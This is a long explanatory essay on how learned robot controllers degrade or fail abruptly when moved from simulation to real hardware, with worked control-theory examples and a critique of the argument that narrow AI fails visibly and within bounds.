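# Graceful and abrupt failure when learned controllers move from simulation to real machines

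## What graceful and abrupt failure mean for a learned controller

A controller is the part of a machine that reads sensors and sets, many times a second, what the motors, valves or magnets do. The machine being controlled, such as a robot, an aircraft or a chemical unit, is called the *plant*. Engineers traditionally derive controllers from equations of the plant and tune them by hand. A *learned controller*, or policy, is a function, usually a neural network, trained to turn sensor readings into actuator commands. Training works by trial and error, and the errors would damage most real plants, so it usually takes place in a simulator. *Sim-to-real transfer* is the step of moving the trained controller from the simulator to the real plant.

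Moving a learned controller from simulation to a real robot can go wrong in quite different ways. The robot may follow its target speed a little less closely than it did in simulation. It may fall before finishing its first step. Or it may walk well for months while its gearboxes wear out early.

Whether learned controllers typically fail gracefully or abruptly has become a question for AI safety as well as for robotics. Learned controllers are *narrow AI*, meaning systems built for one task or domain, with no competence outside it. *General AI* means a system that is competent across most domains and usually able to act on its own. One argument for using narrow engineering AI instead of general AI is that its failures are visible and bounded. Testing that argument requires knowing what "bounded" could mean for a machine in motion. The usual word for it is "graceful", which covers two separate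 properties.

### A robot that takes fifty commands a second

Take a legged robot whose network sends joint commands 50 times a second. The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026), in *Physical AI*, describes such a system: HoST, a learned controller that gets the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 23 powered joints, up off the ground. Every 20 milliseconds the network takes in a short history of the body's tilt, its rate of rotation and the state of the joints, along with the network's own previous output. It puts out a target angle for each joint. A simple servo in each joint then compares target and actual angle 500 times a second and applies a torque of roughly

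torque = K_p × (target angle − actual angle) − K_d × joint speed,

where K_p sets how stiffly the joint pulls towards its target and K_d how strongly it damps the motion. The torque moves the leg, the leg moves the body, the sensors register the change, and the next command starts from there. This circle is the *feedback loop*.

Feedback helps a controller tolerate differences between the simulation and the real machine. If the floor is slipperier than the simulated one, the leg ends up in the wrong place, the next sensor reading shows the error, and the next command corrects it. But a late correction can do harm. *Physical AI* writes the loop's total delay as the sum of delays from perception, state estimation, the network's own computation, communication and the motors. If the total is 40 milliseconds, each command responds to the posture the robot had two commands ago, and a push that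 was right then may now tip the body further over. The *stability margin* is how much extra delay, gain (strength of response to an error) or other mismatch the loop can tolerate before it becomes unstable, meaning that its corrections make errors larger instead of smaller.

Learned controllers practise in simulation, often through reinforcement learning, a training method in which an algorithm runs the simulated robot through a huge number of attempts, scores them, and adjusts the network to raise the scores. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) trained a controller for a four-legged robot called ANYmal on about a quarter of a billion simulated steps, which took some four hours on a desktop computer. This approach was new then but is now common practice, according to the review *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged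 robots* (2026), which adds that the networks are still small, with fewer than ten million adjustable parameters.

*Model mismatch* is any difference between the simulated plant and the real one. For legged robots, *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) attributes most of the mismatch to actuator behaviour and communication delay, and some to errors in modelling ground contact. Some mismatches are simple. For example, HoST's simulated servos ran at 200 cycles a second, while those on the robot ran at 500.

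Engineers can measure the real machine and correct the simulator, or they can use *domain randomization*, training over many varied simulated plants so that the real one is likely to fall within the range. Usually they do both. HoST's training varied the control delay from 0 to 100 milliseconds and shifted the centre of mass by up to 3 centimetres, but its developers still had to adjust the stiffness of the real hips and knees. The drawback of such varied training, as *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* points out, is that the network learns an average solution that fits no particular robot best.

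### Across plants and within a run

One way to distinguish graceful from abrupt failure would be to run the same network on a hundred copies of a robot, each slightly further from the simulator than the last, with a few more milliseconds of delay or a slightly weaker motor, and plot performance J against the size of the mismatch m. If J(m) slopes down measurably while the robots stay upright, the controller shows *graceful degradation*. If J(m) stays flat and then drops to nothing, the controller has a cliff. The same test works with disturbances, such as increasingly hard pushes, on the horizontal axis.

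In a single run of one robot with m held fixed, the important quantity is the time between the first sign of trouble and the harm. An *abrupt failure* is a loss of stability or control that leaves little or no time to act before the harm.

Performance can decline gradually across plants even if the controller fails abruptly within each failed run. Suppose the robot falls in 2 of 100 runs on the best-matched plant, in 5 on the next, then in 9, then in 14. The failure rate rises smoothly, but each fall may take less than a second. Success rates make these two patterns easy to confuse because they average all-or-nothing outcomes. On hardware, HoST stood up in 20 of 20 trials, while a version trained without a term that discourages jumpy outputs stood up in 11 of 20. The lower rate means that 9 trials failed, not that the controller worked at half strength, and it doesn't measure how quickly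 those 9 failed.

The same simplification in training can cause both graceful and abrupt failure on the same machine. *Dynamic Policy Learning for Legged Robot with Simplified Model Pretraining* (2025) describes controllers that were trained on a model treating a four-legged Unitree Go1 as a single rigid block, then put on the real robot without further training. When trotting, the robot missed its target speed by a steady amount but did not fall. When attempting a backflip, it turned too little in the air and landed on its back, because the model left out how extending the legs changes the body's resistance to rotation. The trotting error probably stayed small because a trotting robot touches the ground several times a second and can correct at each step, whereas a robot in mid-air has nothing to push against.

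Experiments on the ANYmal robot show a little of the curve across plants. Hwangbo and colleagues trained one controller with an actuator model learned from measurements on the robot. Its average speed error was 2.2% on the real machine, 1.1% higher than in simulation. They trained two others by the same procedure but with poorer actuator models, one of which was an idealised motor with no delay. Neither could take a single step without falling. The robot's limbs shook violently, and the researchers thought this was probably because the models did not account properly for the delays. On data from walking, the learned model's torque error was about 1 newton-metre and the idealised model's was nearly 6. Somewhere between those two errors, the result changes from a small loss of accuracy to a fall, but three controllers are too few to show whether J(m) slopes or drops in between.

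Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeFall*, had to work out how suddenly the G1 falls because they wanted to train a program to recognise unavoidable falls. In hardware experiments, they found six causes, usually several at once: delay, differences between real and modelled dynamics, sensor noise, pushes, slips and trips. They write that the change from a wobble to an unavoidable fall is gradual, so they labelled the first two-thirds of each recorded fall as safe and the last 100 milliseconds before impact as falling. They left the stretch between out of the training because nobody could label it reliably.

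A hundred milliseconds is five commands from the network, too little time for a person to react, even with a finger on a stop button. A *runtime monitor*, a program that watches the plant or the controller during operation and signals trouble, may be able to act in time if a *fallback controller*, normally a simpler and better understood one, is ready to take over. *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World* (Yang, 2022) used a recovery policy as the fallback for robots close to falling. Whether a failure counts as abrupt therefore depends partly on who or what has to respond.

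### Visible or silent, harmless or damaging

Speed of onset leaves out two things an operator would want to know: whether the failure shows, and whether it costs anything.

A drop in performance can be obvious and harmless. In *SHOES* (2026), a project on fitting legged robots with footwear, a controller trained for bare feet walked backwards visibly more slowly once the robot had shoes on, a problem that could be fixed by removing them. A *silent failure* is damage or loss of margin that the measure of task performance does not show. In a common case described in *Physical AI*, sensor noise or mismatch can make the network's output oscillate at high frequency, which loads the actuators and wears the mechanism. A score based on walking speed may not change while this happens. Loss of margin can be even harder to notice. A software update that adds 10 milliseconds of delay may leave performance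 on a flat floor unchanged but make the robot unable to withstand the next shove.

Damage depends on the plant and its surroundings at least as much as on the controller. A light robot that tips over on a mat just needs to be picked up. Full-size humanoids weigh 30 to 80 kilograms, and Meng and colleagues warn that one uncontrolled fall can destroy sensors and damage actuators beyond repair. A fall could also injure someone standing nearby.

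| | Builds up during the run | Happens within about a second |
|---|---|---|
| Visible, harmless | The robot walks more slowly than commanded | The robot loses balance and hangs from its safety tether |
| Visible, damaging | A blocked joint strains against its target until the motor overheats | A humanoid falls and breaks the sensors in its head |
| Silent, harmless | Joint friction rises and uses up some stability margin that the task never needs | One command arrives late and the next one makes up for it |
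| Silent, damaging | Rapid small oscillations wear the gears while walking speed stays on target | A hard landing cracks a gear tooth and the robot walks on |

The table describes single runs on a single plant. To describe a controller's behavior across plants, we track which cells its runs fall into as mismatch grows. A robot can go directly from the top-left cell to the visible, damaging cell on the right.

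### When switching off is no help

For ordinary machines, cutting the power solves most of this. A *safe state* is a condition in which the plant can be left without harm, and for a lathe or a robot arm bolted to the floor that usually means standing still with the electricity off. Industrial safety standards build on this. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, describe a reference emergency stop by Siemens, their employer, in which two heavy-duty switches disconnect the motors. The electronics that evaluate the stop signal have about a five in a billion chance per hour of a dangerous fault, and certifiers know how to check such figures.

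A walking biped falls when it loses power, because it stays upright only while the controller keeps correcting its balance. The closest it can get to a safe state while upright is an actively balanced standstill, which requires a working controller. A hovering quadrotor has the same problem and falls from a greater height. Both are safe on the ground, with the biped sitting and the quadrotor parked, but the controller has to get them there, and it may be the part that has failed.

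Ding and colleagues found this gap on a real machine, a G1 moving small cubes in a 3 by 1.5 metre cell with a light curtain across the open side and an emergency-stop button. Every component up to and including the safety computer was of a kind that engineers can rate and certify. The safety computer then sent the stop command to a balancing policy on ordinary onboard hardware, for which nobody has a failure rate. The stop command may also arrive mid-step, when the robot is on one foot. ISO's standard for machines with actively controlled stability, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, is a committee draft under review.

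### What the record contains, and what it leaves out

Evidence on how learned controllers fail comes from research papers, flight tests, trials on operating plants, and press reports of incidents. Papers provide by far the most detail, but most of them are about controllers that eventually worked.

Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, complained that papers on physical robots commonly give a success rate with little or no information on the number of runs, the starting conditions or the failures observed. *AGILE* (2026), a workflow for training humanoids, is typical of good recent papers. All five of its tasks transferred to real robots. In a single sentence, its account of the transfer names mismatch in actuators and contact, and policies too aggressive for real motors to follow, as the main failures during development. That account does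 not say how many such policies there were or whether the robots stumbled or crashed. The tracking figures come from a simulator, because the team had no motion-capture system for the hardware. Yet researchers know that failure is common. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) calls transfer to hardware unreliable for the main types of controller. A count does exist for early learned quadrotor controllers, of which about one in dozens transferred successfully.

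Researchers in other fields have measured this filter. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites a comparison in psychology in which 96% of 152 standard papers reported positive results, against 44% of 71 papers that journals had agreed to print whatever the outcome. Psychology is very different from robotics, so these figures do not carry over. The same paper cites a closer case, machine learning for the equations of fluid flow, where 93% of 82 articles claimed to beat traditional methods and 79% of those claims relied on weak baselines.

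Some failures are left out for a more technical reason. In *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026), researchers tried to correct a simulator with data from Digit, a two-legged robot that fell when it tried to walk backwards. Because of the falls, the method had no valid examples of backward walking to match and could not reproduce the problem. Adding the falls to the data did not help, because an unstable robot can fall in many ways. The method works best when the controller already mostly works on the real robot.

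Selective reporting probably makes learned controllers look more graceful than they are, since papers seldom plot results from a policy that shakes the robot to the ground on the first day. Papers can also bias the record the other way, because they do report abrupt failures of rival methods and deliberately weakened versions, as with ANYmal's two poorer actuator models. Researchers have little reason to improve these versions. Press reports cover a robot that falls on stage but not the uneventful hours needed to calculate a failure rate. A failure rate means little without the number of controllers and runs behind it, and for much of the record that number does not exist.

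## The case that narrow engineering AI fails visibly and within bounds

Several prominent writers on AI risk argue that narrow systems can give people most of what they want from AI without anyone building general AI, and that when these systems fail, the damage will be of a familiar kind. For learned controllers, this *substitution argument* suggests a hopeful view of sim-to-real transfer, in which a controller performs somewhat worse on an unfamiliar machine, and engineers notice during testing and retrain it before anyone gets hurt.

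### What the proposals would keep

According to LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the debate, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, coined the term "tool AI" while criticising the Singularity Institute, an early AI safety organisation. He agreed that general AI agents were dangerous but thought nobody needed to build them. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which plots a route and leaves the driving to the user. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, replied that tool AI had similar problems of specification and safety. A learned controller isn't a tool in Karnofsky's sense, because it operates the machine directly instead of advising a person.

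A later definition of tool AI includes self-driving cars and today's military AI. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, defines it in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) as "AI that we can control and that helps us accomplish specific goals". In a talk that November, reported in Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024), he called general AI "unnecessary, undesirable and preventable". He would allow any tool that meets national safety standards, and he wants those standards to be numerical for potentially very harmful products. His model is the approval of jet engines, where he puts the permitted failure rate below 0.0001% per hour, or one in a million. Tegmark doesn't need to claim that narrow systems fail gently, because his definition requires control and a controller that failed too often would not be approved.

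The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, describes general AI as combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and argues that the worst risks arise where all three meet. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has since adopted this scheme. Aguirre says narrow AI has "predictable scope and behavior", though its results can surprise people. A chess program may find a move that no human foresaw, but it will only play chess.

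Aguirre's tool AI is broader than narrow AI. It can include general-purpose systems of roughly human ability, provided people have guaranteed control over them. He compares tools to a chainsaw and general AI to a pet tiger, and he does not promise that tools are safe. His answer to whether society can manage powerful tools is "a clear...maybe".

A learned controller for a humanoid is hard to place in Aguirre's scheme. It acts without supervision and does one job very well, so it has two of his three properties, and he expects systems with two to need "major efforts to manage". He would leave self-driving cars under their existing regulation, without the stricter liability he wants for general AI. But he also points out that driving reliably takes extensive knowledge of the world, even though it is nominally a narrow task.

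Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, comes closest to directly comparing how narrow and general systems fail. In *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016; the co-author is evidently a joke) consider failures of narrow AI as serious as security breaches. Most of these are "unpleasant but tolerable", although their examples include a death. A single failure of a superintelligent system, by contrast, might destroy everything. They believe narrow AI can provide "most conceivable benefits", but doubt that anyone could enforce a ban on general AI.

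Ten years later, Yampolskiy made much the same argument at a conference in Seoul. *AI tools can bring benefits, but superintelligence poses different risks* (Viet Nam News, 2026) paraphrases him as saying that a narrow system usually fails within a limited task, while a general agent can fail in many more ways. He recommended "useful narrow tools for specific problems", such as protein folding, and wanted humans in the loop "to augment rather than to automate". That condition suits a protein model, whose output a biologist can check over a week, but nobody can check the commands of a controller that sends fifty a second to its motors.

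### The argument as numbered premises

None of these writers spells the argument out for machines in motion. Put together in its strongest form, it goes like this:

1. When a narrow engineering system fails, the people running it can see the failure.
2. The harm stays within what the plant can physically reach.
3. Engineers can find the error and correct it by trial.
4. General AI lacks these properties.
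5. Narrow AI can supply most of the benefits that people want from general AI.

Therefore narrow AI is the safer way to get those benefits.

Aguirre, Tegmark and Yampolskiy all state the premise about benefits explicitly. Yampolskiy's remark about limited tasks is a version of the premise about reach. His 2016 paper also supports correction by trial and error, noting that people whose security system fails "get another chance to get it right or at least do better".

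None of the three states that narrow failures are visible. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker mostly imply it by asking what people would notice after switching on a superintelligent system. They ask whether the surroundings would change at once or not at all, and whether the change would come too quickly for people to register. These questions suggest that ordinary AI is easier to watch. The predictable scope Aguirre describes also helps a little, because an operator who knows what a system is for can recognise when it does something else. But this doesn't help when a controller wears down a gearbox while staying within its scope.

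The 2016 paper's list of AI failures from 1959 to 2016 can't settle whether narrow AI fails visibly, because it draws on media reports and so includes only failures that somebody noticed. The paper also repeats a well-known story, possibly a legend, about an image classifier that was meant to recognise tanks but had learned to tell the backgrounds apart. If the story is true, the classifier would have looked successful until someone tried it on new pictures.

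The premise about general AI rests mainly on claims about superintelligence. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker argue that "only one test run would ever be possible". *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks experts' arguments into premises, reports a similar view from Yampolskiy's later interviews, that existential risks offer no second chance and that no guarantee can be permanent for a system that keeps learning and modifying itself. Aguirre's reason also applies to current models. GPT-4's developers trained it to produce text, and it acquired abilities they neither predicted nor intended.

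### Why engineers expect to notice, contain and correct errors

*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper about police use of AI, attributes much of the safety of narrow AI systems to the conditions under which people build them: "bounded tasks, defined data, measurable outputs". Control of a physical plant meets these conditions unusually well.

In *Analysis of Randomization Effects on Sim2Real Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, for example, Josifovski, Malmir and colleagues (2022) trained networks to move two joints of a KUKA industrial robot arm so that its tip reached a given point and stayed there. The network took five numbers as input (the distance to the target along three axes and the two joint angles) and output two joint speeds. Every 20 milliseconds, the researchers subtracted the remaining distance from the score, so a perfect score would be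 zero, and a run that ended early lost extra points for the time left. Measuring this error requires no judgement, whereas checking a chatbot's summary of a legal case requires someone to read it and know the case.

The simulator's prediction can be compared with the result on the real machine. The researchers gave the simulated and real arms the same 50 targets, starting position and speed limit. The best network from an idealised simulation without delay or noise scored about −72 in simulation and −142.5 on the real arm. The penalty nearly doubled, which is hard to miss, and the team found this on a test bench. The total doesn't show whether the arm did a little worse on every target or badly on a few, so it is better evidence that the failure was visible than that it was graceful.

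The network's output was the first limit on the harm it could do, because it could set only two joint speeds. The general agents that worry Yampolskiy may have access to email and bank accounts. An engineer can work out before training how far the arm reaches, how fast it can move and how hard it could hit someone. For the hardware tests, Josifovski and colleagues capped the joints at 20 degrees per second, about a third of the nominal limit in training, and ended a run if either joint came within 20 degrees of its mechanical stop. Teams working with legged robots often hang the machine from an overhead tether for the same purpose.

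Harm within such limits can still be severe. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker's list includes a robot for handling car parts that grabbed and killed a man, and a 1983 false alarm in which an early-warning system reported a nuclear attack. The warning system couldn't move anything itself, but it was dangerous because officers might have acted on its report. A calculation of physical reach therefore has to include the people and machines that act on a system's output.

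Physical control looks strongest in how easily engineers can correct it by trial. ANYmal fell abruptly under its two failed controllers, but the falls were obvious, the researchers could infer a probable cause from them, and training a replacement took only hours. The arm's networks each practised for 40 million steps, over nine days of simulated time, but on 64 simulated arms at once. After a failed test, engineers can change one thing in the simulator, train again and repeat the same test. If the new network is worse, they can reload the old one. If training stops before deployment, the network that runs is the one that passed the test, so Yampolskiy's worry about a system that rewrites itself does not apply.

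Trials alone can't demonstrate failure rates as low as those Tegmark has in mind. If a controller completes 50 independent runs without failing, its true failure rate could still, at the usual 95% confidence, be as high as about 6%. Showing a rate below one in a million per hour would take about three million hours without a failure. Aguirre wants "a number characterizing the probability of something happening", together with a reason to believe it, and he hopes mathematical proof will eventually provide one. For now, he writes, such proof works for quite short programs and simple properties.

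### How domain randomization works

Retraining deals with a mismatch that engineers have already found. Domain randomization is meant to deal with mismatches they haven't measured, and it is the main technical reason to expect a learned controller to get gradually worse, instead of collapsing, as the real plant departs from the simulated one. Josifovski and colleagues used it on the arm as follows:

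1. They chose three quantities that are hard to model exactly: the delay before a reading reaches the network, the way the joints build up torque, and random noise.
2. They set a range for each by widening it until a network trained without randomization lost more than 10% of its performance in simulation. This gave delays of up to a full second and noise of up to 10%. Two coefficients governing torque, stiffness and damping, could each vary from 1 to 100.
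3. During training, the simulator drew new torque coefficients for every attempt, and new delays and noise at every 20-millisecond step.
4. The training algorithm scored each attempt and adjusted the network to raise the average score over all the draws.
5. After 40 million steps, the researchers ran the network on the real arm with no further training.

Let θ be the network's adjustable numbers and ξ one draw of the simulated plant. Ordinary training chooses θ to maximise the score R(θ, ξ₀) on a single plant ξ₀, whereas domain randomization maximises the average of R(θ, ξ) over the whole range of ξ.

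Training on a range of plants affects J(m), the curve of performance against mismatch. A network trained on one plant is not penalized if its performance collapses with a few more milliseconds of delay, because training never includes that delay. Once the range includes such delays, each collapse lowers the average performance, and the algorithm adjusts the network to prevent it. Within the range, training therefore flattens the curve or moves the sharp drop to a larger mismatch.

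Training in randomized simulation improves a controller's performance only on average. Suppose a simulator draws three quantities independently and the robot falls whenever all three are in the top tenth of their ranges, which happens in one attempt in a thousand. If a fall scores zero, preventing these falls would raise the average score by about a tenth of one percent, and the algorithm may well give that up for slightly better performance everywhere else. A controller with a good average score can therefore still fail abruptly when several conditions are extreme at once.

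On the real arm, the network trained with all three kinds of variation from the start had the best score of the learned controllers and the smallest gap between simulation and reality. Networks that began in the idealised simulation and then had all three kinds added at once, or one more kind at each stage, did worse on the real arm than the network trained without variation. Introducing the kinds separately, one after another, usually gave better results. The test used one arm and an easy task, and an arm bolted to the floor can't fall over, so the result shows better transfer but doesn't show what happens on a machine that needs constant balancing.

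### What wide training costs

In simulation, the fully randomized networks performed worst. On a scale from random movement to a conventional solver, which calculates the joint motion from geometry, they ended about 14% short of the solver, while the others ended about 4% short. The fully randomized networks also learned more slowly, and their results varied more between training runs. Josifovski and colleagues warn that too much randomization can stop a network from learning the task at all.

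Some of the loss comes from caution. Imagine a camera mount that points 10 degrees away from its target. Each command turns it by a fraction k of the error in the latest reading, so that

next error = current error − k × measured error.

If readings arrive without delay, k = 1 is the best choice because a single command removes the whole error. If every reading arrives one command late, the mount keeps correcting an error it has already removed, and the angle repeats the cycle 10, 0, −10, −10, 0, 10 indefinitely. With a delay of two commands, the swings grow.

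The error dies away only if k is below 2 with no delay, below 1 with a delay of one command, and below about 0.62 with a delay of two, so training over all three delays rules out the fast setting. Setting k to 0.3 is stable at every delay, but with no delay it takes nine commands to bring the error under half a degree. A neural network is far more complicated than a single number k, but it faces the same compromise if its inputs don't indicate which plant it is controlling. The arm's network had this problem because its five inputs included no history from which it could infer the delay. HoST's network does receive a short history, so it may be able to make larger corrections on a fast plant than on a slow one.

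A cautious controller can be less safe than a bolder one. A robot may need to take a large, quick step to stay upright after a shove, but a network trained on very weak simulated motors may have learned to take smaller steps.

Domain randomization gives no guarantee outside the training range. It assumes either that the range covers the real plant or that training on varied plants makes the network more robust in general. Engineers can check the first assumption only for quantities they can measure, and a range exists only for quantities that someone thought to vary. For example, a simulator whose gears always fit perfectly never produces a worn gearbox with play in its teeth. The network may still work somewhat outside its training range. With k = 0.3, the camera mount still settles at delays of three and four commands, which were never part of its training, but at five its swings grow.

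## The case that control loops fail suddenly

One extra command of delay makes the camera mount unstable. Control theorists regard this as ordinary, because they treat a feedback loop as either stable or unstable, with a threshold between the two. A learned controller also closes a loop around a physical plant, so its performance could stay good over a wide range of mismatch and then collapse when the delay grows by a few milliseconds.

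### One cart at four delays

Take a motorised cart on a rail. Its distance from a mark is x, and the controller sets its speed u. The controller reads the distance and orders the cart back at k times that distance, but each order takes effect τ seconds late:

dx/dt = u(t − τ), with u = −kx.

If k is 10 per second and the cart is 10 cm away, the controller sends it back at 1 metre per second. The cart settles whatever the value of k if there is no delay, but a delay of τ seconds means the controller responds to where the cart was τ seconds ago.

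At the threshold of stability, the cart swings back and forth without the swings growing or shrinking, as in x = cos(ωt). Its velocity is then −ω sin(ωt), and the delayed command is −k cos(ωt − ωτ). The two are equal at every moment only if ω = k and ωτ = π/2, so the correction arrives a quarter of a cycle late. The loop is stable only for shorter delays, when kτ < π/2, or about 1.57. For k = 10 per second, the limit is 157 milliseconds.

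For other delays, trying a solution of the form e^(st) gives s = −k e^(−sτ). The real part of s is the rate at which the error grows or shrinks. Solving this numerically for four delays gives:

| Delay | kτ | What the cart does after a nudge |
|---|---|---|
| 20 ms | 0.2 | Returns smoothly, with the error falling to 37% of its size every 0.08 s |
| 100 ms | 1.0 | Overshoots and rings, each swing about 22% as large as the one a cycle earlier |
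| 150 ms | 1.5 | Rings for a long time, taking about 4.6 s to fade to 37% |
| 170 ms | 1.7 | Swings wider and wider, doubling about every 2.1 s |

The cart shows plenty of warning signs as the delay increases. The cart starts to overshoot at 37 milliseconds. At 125 milliseconds each swing is half as large as the one before, and at 150 the cart takes many seconds to come to rest. Anyone who raised the delay by 10 milliseconds at a time would see these signs and stop.

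The first transfer to a real machine is different because it tests only one delay. A team that trained its controller at 20 milliseconds and then ran it on a machine with a delay of 170 milliseconds would see a smooth return in the simulator and growing swings on the rail, without seeing the behavior at delays in between. ANYmal's two failed controllers may also have been past such a threshold, since the researchers suspected delays there too.

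A loop past the threshold can still fail slowly. At 170 milliseconds, a wobble of 1 cm takes about 7 seconds to reach 10 cm, long enough for a person to press a stop button. But the cart's stability depends only on the product kτ, and a faster loop goes through the same stages in less time. With k = 100 per second, the limit is 15.7 milliseconds, and at 17 milliseconds the wobble grows tenfold in 0.7 seconds. Fast machines therefore tolerate less delay and leave less time to respond once they exceed the limit.

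### Optimal controllers without a margin

Control theorists found in the 1970s that even a good controller does not necessarily stay away from the threshold.

The standard optimal controllers of that time were *linear-quadratic*. They are designed for a plant that obeys linear equations, and they minimise the average squared error plus the squared effort of the motors. If such a controller can measure every variable that describes the plant, it has a guaranteed margin under mild technical conditions, so it stays stable even if the motors are half as strong as expected or many times stronger.

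Real machines seldom measure every variable, so engineers estimate the missing ones with a *Kalman filter*, which runs a copy of the plant model and keeps correcting it with sensor readings. In 1978 John Doyle published a short note showing that a controller combined with this filter has no guaranteed margins. The note's three-word abstract reads "There are none," as *no gain margins lqg* (2017) points out in working through his counterexample step by step.

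Doyle's plant has two variables, both of which grow if left alone. The sensor reads only the first and the motor drives only the second. The designer chooses two numbers: q, the weight of errors relative to effort, and σ, the strength of the random disturbances to expect. Write f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ), and suppose that the real motor is m times as strong as the filter assumes. The loop can be stable only if

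1 + (1 − m)df > 0 and d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df > 0.

With q and σ both at 60, f and d are both 10. The loop then becomes unstable if the motor is more than 1% too strong or more than 8% too weak. Raising q and σ further can shrink this range arbitrarily close to zero. Engineers at the time often raised these two numbers because they believed it made a controller more tolerant of modelling errors.

The filter causes the trouble because it predicts the unmeasured variable by assuming that the motor is exactly as strong as modelled. If the motor is stronger or weaker, the estimate is wrong, and a controller tuned to respond strongly turns the wrong estimate into a large wrong command.

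Training a network on one simulated plant poses a similar problem. The training score doesn't reward stability margin, and the network often has to infer unmeasured quantities, such as the body's speed, from past sensor readings. Doyle chose an extreme plant to make a point, so a trained network may be much less fragile, but optimal performance in the simulator doesn't guarantee robustness.

### Controllers that retune themselves

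An *adaptive* controller addresses mismatch by adjusting itself to the real plant while running. By the end of the 1970s, several such controllers had been proved stable under certain assumptions, including that the model left out none of the plant's dynamics. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, showed that these controllers can become unstable when that assumption fails.

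The proofs held only if the designer knew the basic structure of the plant's equations. But every real machine has fast dynamics that the model leaves out, such as a flexing shaft or a motor that takes time to build up torque. Rohrs and colleagues simulated a simple-looking plant with a one-second response time and added heavily damped fast dynamics that amounted to a lag of about 0.13 seconds.

In the simplest of these designs, each gain changes at a rate equal to the tracking error multiplied by a signal from the loop. This works if the error eventually vanishes. If a steady disturbance keeps the error and the signal oscillating together, their product has a nonzero average, and the gain drifts in one direction without limit.

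In one simulation, the command signal oscillated about 2.6 times a second, the frequency at which the loop's response lagged by half a cycle. The swings and the gains grew steadily before the loop went violently unstable. A slightly larger command signal at half that frequency caused no instability.

Another simulation is more worrying for anyone relying on visible signs of failure. The command was constant, with a small oscillating disturbance at the output. The plant appeared to settle with a small steady error, while one of the gains drifted until the loop became unstable. Rohrs and colleagues found that the time this takes varies inversely with the square of the disturbance that gets through, so halving that disturbance quadruples the quiet period but does not prevent the instability. This silent failure ends abruptly, with almost no warning in the output, although a log of the gains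 would show the drift.

They concluded in 1983 that existing adaptive algorithms were not serious practical alternatives to other methods. By 1985 they had softened this view and accepted adaptive control where a known stable backup could take over. *Instability analysis and improvement of robustness of adaptive control* (1984) distinguished five mechanisms of instability and derived conditions under which a modified controller avoids them in plants with simple main dynamics.

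This history applies, at least as a warning, to networks that keep learning on the machine, but not directly to those whose training ends before deployment, because they have no gains that can drift.

### Small errors that cost little

Nobody designs a controller from a perfect model, yet most controllers work. Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, gave a precise reason for the linear-quadratic case. They analysed the most straightforward method: measure the plant, fit a model, and design the optimal controller as if the model were exact. If the model's coefficients are off by at most ε, the extra cost of running this controller on the real plant is at most

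C × ε²,

where C depends on the plant. A model with a tenth of the error has a hundredth of the guaranteed loss. Since the error of a fitted model typically shrinks with the square root of the number of measurements, a hundred times as much data brings that improvement.

This looks like graceful degradation with a proof attached. The proof only holds, however, if ε is small enough. The camera mount shows why both the gentle slope and the limit belong to the same curve. Give it instant readings, let it try to remove the whole error with each command (k = 1), and add a small random jolt at every step. If the motor turns the mount further than commanded by a fraction e, then

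next error = −e × current error + jolt,

and the average squared error exceeds the best possible by a fraction e²/(1 − e²). A motor that is 10% too strong costs 1%, and one that is 20% too strong costs 4%. At 50% the loss is a third. At 90% the squared error is more than five times its best value, and at 100% it has no limit. An engineer who had tested only the first two motors would reasonably call the controller robust.

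Mania and colleagues find that their result does not contradict Doyle's. Doyle showed that no single tolerance holds for every plant, and they prove that each plant has its own tolerance, which is always above zero but may be tiny. For Doyle's plant with q and σ at 60, it cannot exceed 1% of the motor's strength. They also give a simple example of why a universal tolerance is impossible. If the real motor has a very slight effect and the model treats that effect as zero, the design equations may have no solution.

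The provable tolerance is usually far too small to certify a machine. For controllers with a Kalman filter, it shrinks with the eleventh power of Γ, which is one plus the size of the largest matrix describing the plant and its controller. If Γ is 5 and the cost weights have size 1, the proof covers coefficient errors of at most 0.00000002. The true tolerance may be millions of times larger, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

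An earlier, more cautious controller that explicitly allows for model error has a loss guarantee proportional to ε instead of ε², so it does worse when the model is good. But its stability guarantee extends to larger errors. Domain randomization makes a similar tradeoff, as it did on the KUKA arm.

In some transfers, the gap between simulation and hardware is well within what the controller can tolerate. Esmzad, Yaghmaie and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Data Driven Natural Gradient Descent for Control*, designed four linear controllers from just 24 measurements of a wheeled robot, the ROSbot XL, whose position follows nearly the same equation as the cart's. Two behaved consistently in the simulator and on the robot. A third was hard to tune and less consistent on the hardware, and the fourth produced smoother motion there than in simulation. The team reported no instability. However, this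 robot tolerates controller errors well because it stands still when its wheels stop, so the results are little evidence about machines that have to balance.

### Errors that multiply when a network copies an expert

Many controllers learn by *imitation*, from recordings of what an expert did, rather than by practising in a simulator. Such a controller may copy the expert almost perfectly in the recorded situations and still fail, because each small error moves the plant slightly away from those situations, and the next error may then be larger.

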